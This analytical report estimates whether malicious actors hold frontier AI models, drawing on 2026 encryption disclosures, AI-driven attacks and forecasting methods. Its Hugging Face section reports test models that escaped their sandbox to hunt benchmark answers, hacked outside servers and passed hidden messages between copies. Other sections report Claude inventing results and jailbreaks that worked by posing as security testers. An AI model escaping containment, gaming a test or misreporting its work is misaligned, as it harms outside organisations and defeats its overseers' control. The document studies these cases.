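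Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI examined the forgery that June and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The certificate dated from February 2010, so they had kept the variant secret for at least two years and four months. But Stevens and two colleagues had published a similar attack in 2007, and in December 2008 a team that included them used one to forge a certificate. Flame's makers had skilled cryptographers of their own, but outside researchers could already do much the same thing. The Washington Post attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, but neither country confirmed it.

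| Secret | Known in secret | Known publicly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6.8 years |
| Cocks's system (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2.8 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | at least 16 years |
| Flame's variant of the MD5 attack | February 2010 or earlier | June 2012 | at least 2.3 years |

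### The encryption reports of late 2026

In early December 2026 The Free Press Journal (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that US officials had claimed OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards protecting banks and national secrets. The public statements confirm part of this.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They named no company or algorithm, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had learned of it from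 the Americans through classified channels, so his confirmation isn't fully independent.

ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies came forward on 5 December. In a joint statement, they wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

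So two leading developers had a secret of this kind, which internal models helped them find. None of the statements mentions working software that breaks a standard. A weakness can reduce the work an attack needs to a thousandth of what was expected and still leave the attack too slow to be practical. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

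Nobody has said officially which algorithms are affected. The companies did say that the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, are not. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to remove several older methods, without calling any of them broken, and suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may do as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used system based on elliptic curves (thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Elliptic curves, which experts already expected quantum computers to threaten, are therefore the most likely candidate, but this is a guess.

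It is also hard to tell how urgent the problem is. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, but Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The companies' plans may be the best clue, because they moved the upgrade of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and doing that just for show would be expensive.

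### A second discovery, and the rumours

Many people confused these weaknesses with a result that Anthropic published on 30 November, in which an internal research version of Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is useless in practice. Reviewers estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official confirmed the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

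Outsiders had suspected a secret for weeks. On 22 October Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, cited a blogger who had asked why OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematics papers contained no cryptography. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells". Employees posted vague hints, and some researchers claimed to have seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. One man who had been briefed on Anthropic's paper published a hash of its title, presumably to prove later that he had known it, and somebody worked out the title by the next morning.

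The rumours were right that a secret existed but often wrong about what it was. People on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken, and the leaked title belonged to the harmless paper. An outsider who treated what OpenAI's list left unsaid as evidence would have reached the right conclusion about six weeks before the government's announcement. But people often read meaning into silences, and nobody keeps a record of the times when nothing was being hidden.

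The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* repeats a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". If the report is true, even OpenAI doesn't know everything its models could do in codebreaking.

We can't compute this lead because the companies gave no starting date and the methods are still secret. "In recent months" suggests less than a year so far. An earlier case gives a firmer limit. Birch describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview, working mostly alone for about 60 hours, found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, or by a factor of

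2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

Anthropic reported this in July 2026. Its staff had been using Mythos Preview only since 24 February, so the secret can't have lasted much more than five months.

### Why famous secrets make a poor base rate

The table of historical leads includes only cases in which a secret group was ahead and somebody later admitted or discovered it. We therefore can't use it to get a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases and is where forecasters start before they look at the details. If we did, we would expect secret groups to be years ahead.

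Suppose outsiders made 50 important discoveries in codebreaking over several decades, agencies had secretly made ten of them first, and the public later learned about three of those ten secret leads. Someone who looked only at these three famous cases would find agencies ahead every time, while someone who counted all 50 discoveries would find them ahead in three, or 6%. The true rate would be 10 out of 50, or 20%. None of these figures would include secret discoveries that outsiders never made themselves.

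There are also less famous counterexamples. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, another powerful attack on DES. IBM had not designed the tables to resist it especially well, which suggests that the designers, and perhaps the NSA, didn't know about it 20 years earlier.

The leads also look shorter in recent decades. Secrets may not last as long as they used to, but we would see the same pattern if nothing had changed. A list made in 2026 can include only the short leads from recent years, because a 16-year secret that began in 2015 won't come out until 2031.

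### From a secret idea to a secret model

The historical secrets were ideas, whereas an AI model is a large and expensive object. A discovery made with such a model falls in between.

| | Codebreaking idea, 1970s | Leading AI model, 2026 | Discovery made with an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | one to a small team | a large expert team | a few, plus the model |
| Cost | salaries | about $700 million in chip rental for a run the size of Grok 4's | about $100,000 of computing for HAWK |
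| Visible hardware | none | large data centres | none beyond what the model already uses |
| Commercial pressure to publish | very little | strong, since developers need customers | some, but danger is a reason to wait |
| Main employers of the experts | governments and a few companies | private companies | the same companies |

The last row probably matters most. Outside government, hardly anyone worked on cryptography in 1970, so GCHQ and the NSA could lead because they had most of the experts. In AI, the companies have most of the experts. OpenAI and Anthropic were in GCHQ's position in 2026, and people there found the secret weaknesses. Officials described the discoveries as disclosures from the companies, which is a further weak sign that the NSA had no better model, though an agency that already knew of the weaknesses might have said the same.

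A secret general AI model three years ahead of the public would also be far more surprising than a secret mathematical idea three years ahead. At 15 ECI points a year, the lead would be 45 points, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the best released models in November 2026. The secret group would have had to make all of that progress independently, on its own chips and without the thousands of people who made it publicly. The months that developers keep models in-house are a much better guide to the size of a secret lead in whole models than the years in the cryptography table.

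However, commercial pressure doesn't always make companies reveal their secrets. IBM, a private company, kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years because the secrecy was useful to a government. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. A Chinese company could keep a dangerous ability secret for the same reason as IBM, even if it sold everything else it made.

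Discoveries are also easier to steal than models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that outsiders have recently hacked AI companies and could take any codebreaking method the companies find. If transfers were limited to one million bits per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 185 days, while copying a one-megabyte paper would take eight seconds. A spy who read the paper would benefit from a leading model's work without having a copy of the model or being able to query it.

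The cryptography cases make one route to claim A, a leading model of a malicious actor's own, somewhat more plausible. A small group could have discovered a better way to train models and kept it secret, much as Cocks and his colleagues kept theirs. Because the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, a group whose methods were two years ahead would need only a ninth as much. The rough figure of 870,000 chips for a leading model in late 2026 would drop to

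870,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 97,000

A large state could find that many. But Cocks could check his method with pencil and paper, whereas a secret team would need large, expensive experiments to learn whether its idea was any good.

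## What attacks reveal about the attacker's model: GTG-1002 and Hugging Face

A malicious actor can hide chips and staff, but an attack leaves traces on the victim's computers and sometimes in an AI company's records. Investigators have studied in detail two attacks in which AI did most of the work. In the first, they knew which model the attackers used but not what else the attackers had. In the second, nobody could identify the model for several days, and the victim's guesses were wrong.

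### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

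The hackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as security testers. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, and collected and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most sensitive steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic named no victims, didn't say which Claude model the group used, and didn't explain how it traced the group to the Chinese state. It also had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since its report argues that defenders need Claude too. But the story is embarrassing for Anthropic, whose product helped spies get into government agencies. The company also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

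The 80 to 90% figure depends on what one counts. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes, which puts the human share of the time between 1% and 14%. But those minutes included the decision to go ahead with the attack and left out the work of building the system that directed Claude. The group mostly used security tools that anyone can download for free.

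### Does renting a model mean lacking one?

A state group that rents an American model probably doesn't have an equally good one of its own. Everything it sends goes to a company that can read it, ban the account and warn the victims, as Anthropic did. A group with its own model could avoid that risk.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state group has a model as good as Claude. Suppose also that a group without one would rent Claude with a probability of 60%, and a group with one would do so with a probability of 20%. Once we learn that the group rented Claude, the chance that it has an equal model falls to

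(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 3.6%

If groups with their own model would still rent Claude 40% of the time, the result is 6.9%, and the evidence is much weaker. They might do so for several reasons.

Renting a model is cheap because a group can start with a few accounts and needs no chips. Renting also offers some cover, because requests to a popular service look like ordinary business traffic and a stolen account points to its real owner. But it hides the group only from the victim, so an intelligence agency that has an equally capable model of its own would probably value this cover less than an ordinary criminal does.

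A state is also made up of many units, and one may lack a model that another has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Two of them were undergraduates, and a Chinese military laboratory with a secret model would be unlikely to share it with students. GTG-1002 seems to have handed its access to some victims over to other teams, so it too may have been one unit among several.

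Finally, the Russian evidence counts against the idea that a state would save its best model for its most important targets. Anthropic linked another group of Claude users to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. These users went after Ukrainian government and military staff, European diplomats and makers of drone parts, who are among Russia's most important targets in wartime. Unless Russia was also using something better elsewhere, it was relying on Claude for some of its most valuable spying.

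GTG-1002 is therefore modest evidence that, in September 2025, the group had no other model as capable as the one it used. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese state as a whole, and weaker still about the end of 2026. At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier would have risen by about 19 points in the 15 months between those dates.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside its systems, taking credentials and reaching some internal datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". It had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model the system used. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight one without restrictions.

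Other outlets repeated the idea of an unknown attacker. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* referred to "attackers" who might have used either kind of model. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted the attack with earlier ones, in which AI only wrote code or phishing messages, or automated single tasks.

The attack looked more advanced than anything criminals had done with AI before, and the model had evidently not refused to help. An observer could reasonably have gone further and suspected that some unknown group had a very capable model of its own, either stolen or secretly trained.

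The table uses invented inputs to show why this conclusion was premature even with the information available on 16 July. The first column of numbers is how likely each explanation might have seemed for a serious AI-driven intrusion in general. The second is how likely each explanation was to produce an attack like this one, in which an AI worked alone from start to finish and there was no sign of tampering with the public models on the site.

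| Explanation | Before the details | Chance of an attack like this | After the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actor with a public model | 95% | 5% | 80% |
| Malicious actor with a hidden or stolen top model | 2% | 30% | 10% |
| Somebody's test or experiment out of control | 3% | 20% | 10% |

A hidden model fits the details best, but it was so unlikely beforehand that its probability rises to only 10%. A test that got out of control is just as likely. Hugging Face noticed that the attacking software appeared to be built on a security research tool, which would fit a test, although criminals use such tools too.

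### What had happened

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been working on ExploitGym, the test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with some of their safeguards switched off. They got out of their isolated test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines and downloaded four private code collections.

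One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form. An internal model caused most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) first called it "an even more capable pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. Only a few OpenAI staff had used it.

An observer who had guessed on 16 July that somebody had an undisclosed model near the top of the ranking would therefore probably have been right, but wrong to assume that the model belonged to a malicious actor. No person had ordered the attack, and the model belonged to OpenAI, which was already known to have such models. Hugging Face was also right that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", because OpenAI had turned off safeguards for a test.

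The attack also made a single copy of the model look more capable than it was, because many copies of a good model with plenty of computing time can look to the victim much like one copy of a better model. Copies working on separate tasks found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this gave them abilities well beyond those of any one copy. Some copies also had far more computing time per task than OpenAI sells to customers.

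The companies identified the culprit by comparing records, not by judging how clever the attack was. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

Even OpenAI didn't know at first that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had warned the company of suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. If a journalist had asked that day whether OpenAI's models were responsible, the company could have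 honestly said it had no reason to think so. A developer's denial in the first days after an attack is therefore weak evidence that its models weren't involved.

Anthropic's models have also attacked outside organisations during tests, so anyone investigating the next mysterious AI attack should start with a higher probability of an accident than the 3% in the table. They should also expect less capable models to carry out such attacks. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-weight ones, would soon reach comparable abilities.

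### Which models attackers use

Investigators published an unusual amount about these two cases. Google and Anthropic give a broader picture in their regular reports on attackers they have caught using AI.

In February 2026 Google found state hackers using its Gemini models to research victims and write code. One group in China had used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google also found that Xanthorox, which criminals advertised as a custom AI for writing malware, was a combination of Gemini, other commercial models and open-source software, as @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026) explains. It would have been a mistake to treat the advertisement as evidence of a secret criminal model.

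In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a China-linked group that pooled accounts for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models to share the cost. It also described Android spyware that sends its requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Attackers often choose a model that is good enough for the job, so a weak model in an attack doesn't mean the attacker has nothing better.

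In one case in that report, criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because their exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't think the model was Gemini, but couldn't say which model it was. The code showed that the criminals had used AI, but not how capable the model was.

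By September, Google was watching another China-linked espionage group use Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack code and phishing messages. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that Google considered the cost of top models and powerful chips one of the main barriers for attackers. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

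In November, Google reported its first case of attackers fully automating both the search for flaws and their exploitation. It found the software, called exploit_agent, on a server the attackers had left exposed. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, exploit_agent used several AI models, and its operators seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A group with the world's third-best model would probably choose more valuable targets.

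Anthropic's September report covers spies, extortionists and political activists who used Claude. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It got some companies' passwords for AI services but never reached the model. The attempt shows that criminals want top models, and suggests that this group had no model as good.

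Anthropic also found a reseller that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Some attackers may therefore be wrong about which model they are using, so even a confession or a captured chat message wouldn't always prove which one it was.

### What developers can't see

All these reports have the same bias, because developers see only the requests that reach their own services. For example, one Anthropic study covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It can't include anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computers, or anyone whose misuse Anthropic missed.

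An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 groups of attackers, of which 60 rent models, 30 use downloaded ones and 10 have hidden or stolen ones. Developers catch half of the renters. Investigators identify the model used by only 5% of the other 40 groups, because they must work from traces left on victims' machines. The public then hears about 30 renters and, on average, two others. Rented models make up 94% of the known cases but only 60% of all cases.

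With ten hidden models in use, the chance that the public hears of none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

and if only one intelligence agency has such a model, the chance is 95%. The lack of reports about hidden models is therefore very weak evidence that there aren't any.

Investigators can also learn from exposed servers what an attacker runs outside the developers' services. But they find these servers when attackers make mistakes, and an agency careful enough to keep a top model secret is less likely to leave its server exposed.

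The reports show that state groups from several countries, with important targets, often chose to rent models in 2026 despite the risk of discovery. That would be surprising if secret models of equal quality were common, though one agency could still have such a model and share it with nobody.

### What evidence of a hidden model would look like

Skill alone used to be a useful clue to an attacker's identity, because only a few organisations could run a complicated operation. Anthropic now considers it unreliable, since AI lets individuals do work that once required a team. Better evidence would have to distinguish a hidden top model from a public one, and most of the possible signs can be explained without a hidden model.

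| Observation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds at something no released model can do in tests | Human experts did the hard part, or the attacker ran many copies for much longer than testers do |
| One group uses many previously unknown flaws within weeks | A state agency had collected them over years, or a released model found them |
| AI clearly ran the attack, but no developer finds matching requests | The attacker used a downloaded model, or developers missed the requests |
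| The AI never refuses a harmful task | Someone removed an open-weight model's safeguards, or a developer switched them off for a test |
| A group stops renting models while its attacks improve | It switched to a downloaded model or got better at hiding its accounts |
| The AI writes like a restricted model | Its developer trained it on that model's answers |
| Criminals advertise a powerful model of their own | They are reselling access to a commercial one, as with Xanthorox |
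| Investigators find a file of weights that matches no published model | Someone retrained an open-weight model |

The weights file would be by far the best evidence, because investigators could run the model and measure its capabilities. If it scored well above every open-weight model, retraining would no longer be a convincing explanation. Investigators could also ask the leading developers to compare the file with their own models, which might show whether it was a stolen copy or a new model.

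The other observations are more persuasive together. A downloaded model can explain why no developer finds matching requests, but not an ability that no released model has. Hugging Face's attacker showed unusual ability and no refusals, and for several days nobody could connect it to a developer. Before concluding that a malicious actor has a hidden model, investigators would need the leading developers to search their own test systems as well as their customers' requests.

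## How to combine the evidence into a probability

We can estimate the probability that a malicious actor holds a top-three model by breaking it into parts and estimating each one, though nobody can measure it. Someone who disagrees with one part can then change it and get a new answer.

1. Choose one of the claims, A to D, and a date.
2. List the separate routes by which the claim could be true.
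3. Give each route a low, a central and a high probability.
4. Consider whether the routes tend to occur together.
5. Combine them.
6. Change one input at a time to see which matters most.

The date matters because the ranking changes quickly. TecAdmin lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November 2026, so a top-three model stolen on 8 November could have dropped out of the top three within two weeks. The estimates below are for 1 December 2026. They count criminal groups and hostile state agencies as malicious actors. They include Chinese agencies among these, which some people dispute.

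### Adding up the routes

Claim B, that a malicious actor possesses a copy of somebody else's top-three model, could be true by at least three routes. A spy might have lasting access to a developer's systems and copy each new model (say 5%). A state might have carried out a single theft recently enough for the model to still be in the top three (2%). Or a copy might have leaked through a business partner or gone to criminals (1%). The claim is false only if none of these has happened. If the routes are independent, the probability that it is true is

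1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 7.8%

The routes may not be independent, since poor security makes all of them more likely, but the total lies between 5% and 8% however much they overlap. It is 5% if the two less likely events happen only when a spy also has lasting access, and 5 + 2 + 1 = 8% if no two of the events ever happen together.

Overlap matters more when the probabilities are large. Three routes with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 10% give a combined probability of 62% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 80% if they aren't.

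A single route can also require several steps to succeed. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If a spy has a 20% chance of getting into a developer's network, the next factor is the chance that a spy who got in could also copy the weights. That may be much higher than the chance for an average attacker, because a spy good enough for the first step is probably good at the second.

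### Where a hostile model would rank

For Claim A, that a malicious actor has built a top-three model itself, we also need to estimate how good the model would have to be. We can use published scores for released models, but have to give each internal model a range of possible scores. We then work out how often a malicious actor's model with a given score would rank in the top three.

Suppose three developers have released models with ECI scores of 174, 171 and 169. The first is Claude Fable 5.2's record score, as reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the other two are invented. Suppose also that each developer has an 80% chance of having an internal model three points better than its released one, a 10% chance of having one eight points better, and a 10% chance of having nothing better.

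| Developer | Released model | Internal model, usual case (80%) | Internal model, large jump (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 174 | 177 | 182 |
| Second | 171 | 174 | 179 |
| Third | 169 | 172 | 177 |

A hostile model that scores 173 loses to one released model. To be in the top three, it can lose to at most one internal model as well. The first two developers each have a 90% chance of an internal model above 173, and the third has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent,

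P(no internal model is better) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%

P(exactly one is better) = 8.1% + 8.1% + 0.1% = 16.3%

The hostile model is therefore in the top three about 17% of the time. It would be in the top three 0.1% of the time if it scored 170, and 99% of the time if it scored 175. If the first developer had a second internal model with the same chances, the hostile model's 17% chance would fall to about 2.5%.

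Nobody knows the hostile model's score either. Suppose that a secret project has a 90% chance of scoring below 170, a 7% chance of 173 and a 3% chance of 175. Its chance of a top-three model is then

0.07 × 17.2% + 0.03 × 99.1% ≈ 4.2%

This is close to the 5% guessed earlier for a secret Chinese project, but only because the invented scores are similarly pessimistic. With more models, a computer can draw a random score for each from its range, rank the models, and repeat 10,000 times. The estimate is the share of rounds in which the hostile model ranks in the top three.

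Published intervals can supply some of the ranges. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated ECI scores for two models without one. Converting the Artificial Analysis score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave 158.3 (80% interval 154.5 to 162.0). A later direct calculation from early benchmark results gave 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). The estimate for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was 161 (158 to 166). If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, K3 would score higher than Mythos Preview in about 1% of random draws.

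Even released models can be hard to rank. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third on Arena with 1,513 points (± 9), according to ITHome. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511 (± 6). If those margins are 95% intervals, the chance that Neon really ranks above Muse Wonder is only about 64%.

The scores must also come from the same edition of an index. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), but 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In the example above, a two-point difference is enough to turn a 17% chance into near certainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the index that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

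Models may rank differently in a particular field than they do on a general score. Lee put GPT-6 Astra first overall and in mathematics, but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Someone worried about hacking would need to repeat the calculation with hacking scores.

### How many internal models to include

The rank calculation depends on how many internal models exist, including those that outsiders have never heard of. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture for a similar problem, counting the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

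For AI models, the two catches could be a list of internal models that developers have disclosed and a list of those that leaks have revealed. Suppose there are 10 models on the first list and 6 on the second, with 4 on both. Leaks have then revealed 4 of the 10 disclosed models, or 40%. If leaks reveal the same share of all internal models, the total is

10 × 6 ÷ 4 = 15

The lists name 12 different models between them (10 + 6 − 4), so an estimated three remain unseen.

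This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a model's chance of being on the other. Anthropic confirmed only after the leak that it was testing Mythos, so a leak can lead to a disclosure. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With five models on both lists, the estimated total is 12, and only one is unseen. But journalists may not investigate a model that its developer has already described, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. With only two models on both lists, the estimate is 30, and 16 are unseen.

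The method also can't count models that can't appear on either list. If a military laboratory with no leaks or disclosures had five more models, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 15. Capture–recapture can therefore help estimate how many unreleased models companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have, but it can't detect the kind of secret state project that would make claim A true.

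### An estimate for each claim

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They draw on the evidence for each route, but most are guesses that readers can replace with their own.

| Claim and route | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: built a top-three model** | | | |
| Secret project of the Chinese state | 0.3% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Company secretly building for a hostile agency | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
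| Any other state or a criminal group | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| *A combined* | *0.4%* | *2.1%* | *14%* |
| **B: possesses a copy of one** | | | |
| Lasting access inside a developer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Single recent theft by a state | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| Leak through a partner, or theft by criminals | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| *B combined* | *1.6%* | *7.8%* | *28%* |
| **C: used one for work its safeguards should stop, during 2026** | | | |
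| Bypass of a public model's safeguards | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Account at a contractor or partner | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Disloyal employee | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| *C combined* | *25%* | *62%* | *91%* |

The combined figures assume that the routes are independent. The low and high totals are more extreme than an ordinary uncertainty range, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction to produce them. That could still happen. For example, if the developers' security is much worse than it looks, all three probabilities for claim B are too low.

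For claim A, the central estimate for a secret Chinese project is the earlier 30% × 5%, or 1.5%. The high estimate is 80% × 15%, or 12%. Raising only one of the two factors gives at most 4.5%. A reader who doesn't count the Chinese state as malicious can delete the first row, which reduces the probability of claim A to about 0.6% or less.

For claim B, the figure for a single theft is the earlier 1.7%, rounded up, which assumed two serious attempts a year. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a version of RAND's scale in which leading state hackers carry out over 100 routine operations a year worldwide, against all kinds of targets. It is therefore a modest assumption that two of them target the weights of leading AI models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) also rates the companies' security at roughly SL3. The absence of reported thefts hardly lowers the figure for a recent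 theft.

The 5% for lasting access is much harder to justify. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's research secrets leak them to a foreign rival, rising to 1% in 2026. He bases the lower figure on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. Among 1,000 such employees, 1% would be ten people. This is a good reason to allow for a probability as high as 20%, but it doesn't make claim B nearly certain, because passing on a research idea is much easier than copying terabytes of weights.

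The estimate for claim B depends more on the chance of lasting access than on the chance of a single theft or a leak. Raising the chance of lasting access from its low to its high value, with the other inputs fixed, moves the total from 4% to 22%. The same change moves the total from 6% to 13% for a single theft and from 7% to 10% for a leak. Better evidence about spies inside the companies would therefore improve the estimate far more than another study of how fast models lose their rank.

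Claims A and B together give the chance that a malicious actor has the weights of a top-three model:

1 − (0.979 × 0.922) ≈ 10%

The result ranges from 2% with every input at its low value to 38% with every input at its high value. The chance that the actor has exactly the third-best model is lower. It would be about a third of the overall probability if a thief were equally likely to have stolen any one of the top three.

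Claim C would be close to certain if it included ordinary use with safeguards, so the table counts only cases where the actor got dangerous help that the safeguards should have stopped. The US government's reported suspicion about a China-linked group and Anthropic's poor screening of contractors both make this plausible. But Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos through August, so 40% for a bypass may be too high.

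For claim D, the chance that a downloaded model is good enough comes from the measured lag of open-weight models. For the other routes, the estimate starts at the 10% for claims A and B and rises with the allowed lag, because older thefts count and a secret project can qualify with a weaker model.

| Allowed lag | Download is good enough | Any other route | Claim D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 12% | 15% |
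| 6 months | 30% | 17% | 42% |
| 9 months | 70% | 22% | 77% |
| 12 months | 97% | 25% | 98% |

At three months, most of the probability comes from theft and secret training. At nine months or more, the probability depends almost entirely on open-weight models, and the guesses about spies hardly change it.

### Published forecasts

Several forecasting sites have asked about stolen weights, but few people answered. On 9 May 2026, the *Will a major AI lab announce* market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would report a theft of its weights before 2027. The theft of any proprietary model would count, even an old one.

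Two traders in that market argued for much lower figures, 18% and about 25%. One pointed out a "triple hurdle": an attack must succeed, the thief must take weights rather than other data, and the company must announce it. A rough calculation also supports a lower figure. If the chance of a theft in a year is 10% and the chance that it becomes public is 20%, the chance of a publicly known theft is only 2%. That calculation covers only recent top models, so the market's figure should be higher than 2%, but 41% is hard to justify.

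Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* covers a narrower event, the theft of OpenAI weights by the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. On 9 September, fourteen forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. A forecaster who strongly suspected a theft could still give a low number if they doubted it would be confirmed in time.

Forecasts with later deadlines are higher. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a 65% chance that any frontier developer's weights would be stolen or leaked before 2030, based on six forecasters. Dean reports "strong consensus" among people polled at AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model by then. In his own scenario, China succeeds in early 2027. People at such workshops know the defences well, but they probably worry about theft more than most experts do.

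A year later, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50%. Only three people had traded, and new markets often start at 50%, so the number contains almost no information. The question's rules are more useful. They define who counts as Russian and how large the developer must be, require that a stolen model's training be at least 70% complete, and list whose accusation counts. A forecast about a secret event needs this much detail, or people will argue afterwards about whether the event happened.

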